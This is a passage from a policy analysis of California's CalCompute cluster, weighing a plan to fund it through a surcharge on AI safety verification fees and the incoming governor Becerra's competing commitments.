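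GovOps may not need one. In a statement in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, praised GovOps's report for recommending that evaluators work inside the companies. Such evaluators would presumably use the companies' own computers. CalCompute would then be most useful for work that doesn't need the closed files, such as testing open-weight models or reading records of what AI agents did. If an open-weight model was good enough to read those records, METR could have run it on a public cluster instead of relying on OpenAI's credits to investigate OpenAI.

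Safety testing is a reasonable use of public chips, but section 11546.8 also requires the cluster to widen access to compute, and a facility reserved for testing would barely do that. The legislature would have to amend or replace the clause to build such a facility.

### Money from the companies it would check

Under GovOps's plan, CalCompute would no longer depend on the General Fund, which did not provide the money it needed in 2026. Its funding would instead depend on the rate of a surcharge on verification fees and on how much companies pay for verification, a market that barely exists. METR estimated in 2024 that testing one model cost up to a few million dollars. If developers had 20 models checked each year at $5 million each, they would pay $100 million in fees, and a 10 percent surcharge would raise $10 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 5 million GPU-hours, enough to run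 about 570 GPUs all year.

This would be generous funding for independent safety research but far too little for the public option that Foster described. Matching Empire AI's $50 million a year would take a 50 percent surcharge on the same fees, or five times as much verification. GovOps wants checks at every stage, so fees could well grow fivefold. The companies could afford $500 million in fees, which is about 1 percent of what OpenAI alone had committed to spend on compute in 2026.

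The state hasn't settled who will pay those fees, though. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, praised the GovOps report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verification organisations. Having the state pay is worth considering because evaluators now audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them, as CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes, and an auditor has reason to please whoever hires it. But if the state paid the verification organisations directly, companies would pay no fees for the surcharge to apply to.

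A compulsory charge is still much better than the donations that worried the Future of Life Institute in 2024, because a company can't stop paying it when it dislikes a researcher's findings. But the cluster would still depend on the industry as a whole. If five developers paid equal shares and one stopped training frontier models, the cluster would lose a fifth of its income from the charge. If Congress overrode California's verification rules, it could lose all of that income. Its managers would therefore have a financial interest in keeping verification compulsory, which seems harmless enough, and in a healthy frontier AI industry, which is awkward for a body that might find a model too dangerous to run.

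A surcharge on safety checks would also discourage careful developers from buying more than the compulsory minimum. If testing costs about the same for every large model, the surcharge would burden the smallest developers most. The state could avoid both effects by charging in proportion to revenue or training compute.

From an antimonopoly perspective, the surcharge would fall on the wrong companies. ESCA Action's complaint was about companies that own the computers, but the surcharge would apply to companies that develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute, would pay it, while a company that only rented out chips would not. Google would pay for its models but not for its cloud. If CalCompute helped smaller developers take business from the largest ones, it would shrink the companies that fund it.

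California's tax law would probably push the cluster further towards safety work. The state constitution treats most compulsory charges as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in both houses, but it exempts charges that cover the state's reasonable costs of regulating, such as inspections and audits. A surcharge that funds testing of the payers' own models could reasonably qualify for that exemption, but one that funds a startup's training run or a Cornish language model almost certainly wouldn't.

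The simplest way to protect the other users would be to keep two accounts. Surcharge money would pay for computing time for safety testing, and General Fund money would pay for everyone else's, on the same machines where security allowed. Testers could then not crowd out students just because testing had steadier funding. But this only works if the legislature provides General Fund money, which it has not yet done.

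### What Becerra has promised

Becerra, a Democrat who takes office in January 2027, has made the clearest promise of public money so far. His campaign agenda has a separate item on CalCompute, which pledges to make the cluster operational and ensure "broad, equitable access". The item doesn't mention safety testing, and the agenda covers safety law elsewhere. Becerra's campaign made the economic case for CalCompute in terms similar to ESCA Action's.

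Becerra took up the safety proposals later. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to two safety requirements that Newsom had just called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). In a statement published by the governor's office after the election, Becerra welcomed GovOps's report as a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. The statement does not mention CalCompute.

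His two commitments could therefore produce two different clusters. If Becerra relies on the surcharge, the cluster will probably be small, late and mainly for testing, since the state has until 2028 to certify the verifiers whose fees would pay for it. If he keeps the campaign promise as written, he will need General Fund money, and he will have to decide on that much sooner, because California's governor must propose a budget by 10 January, less than a week after Becerra takes office. If the legislature approved even a modest sum in that budget for section 11546.8, the state could appoint the official consortium in the summer of 2027, with a new deadline for its report.
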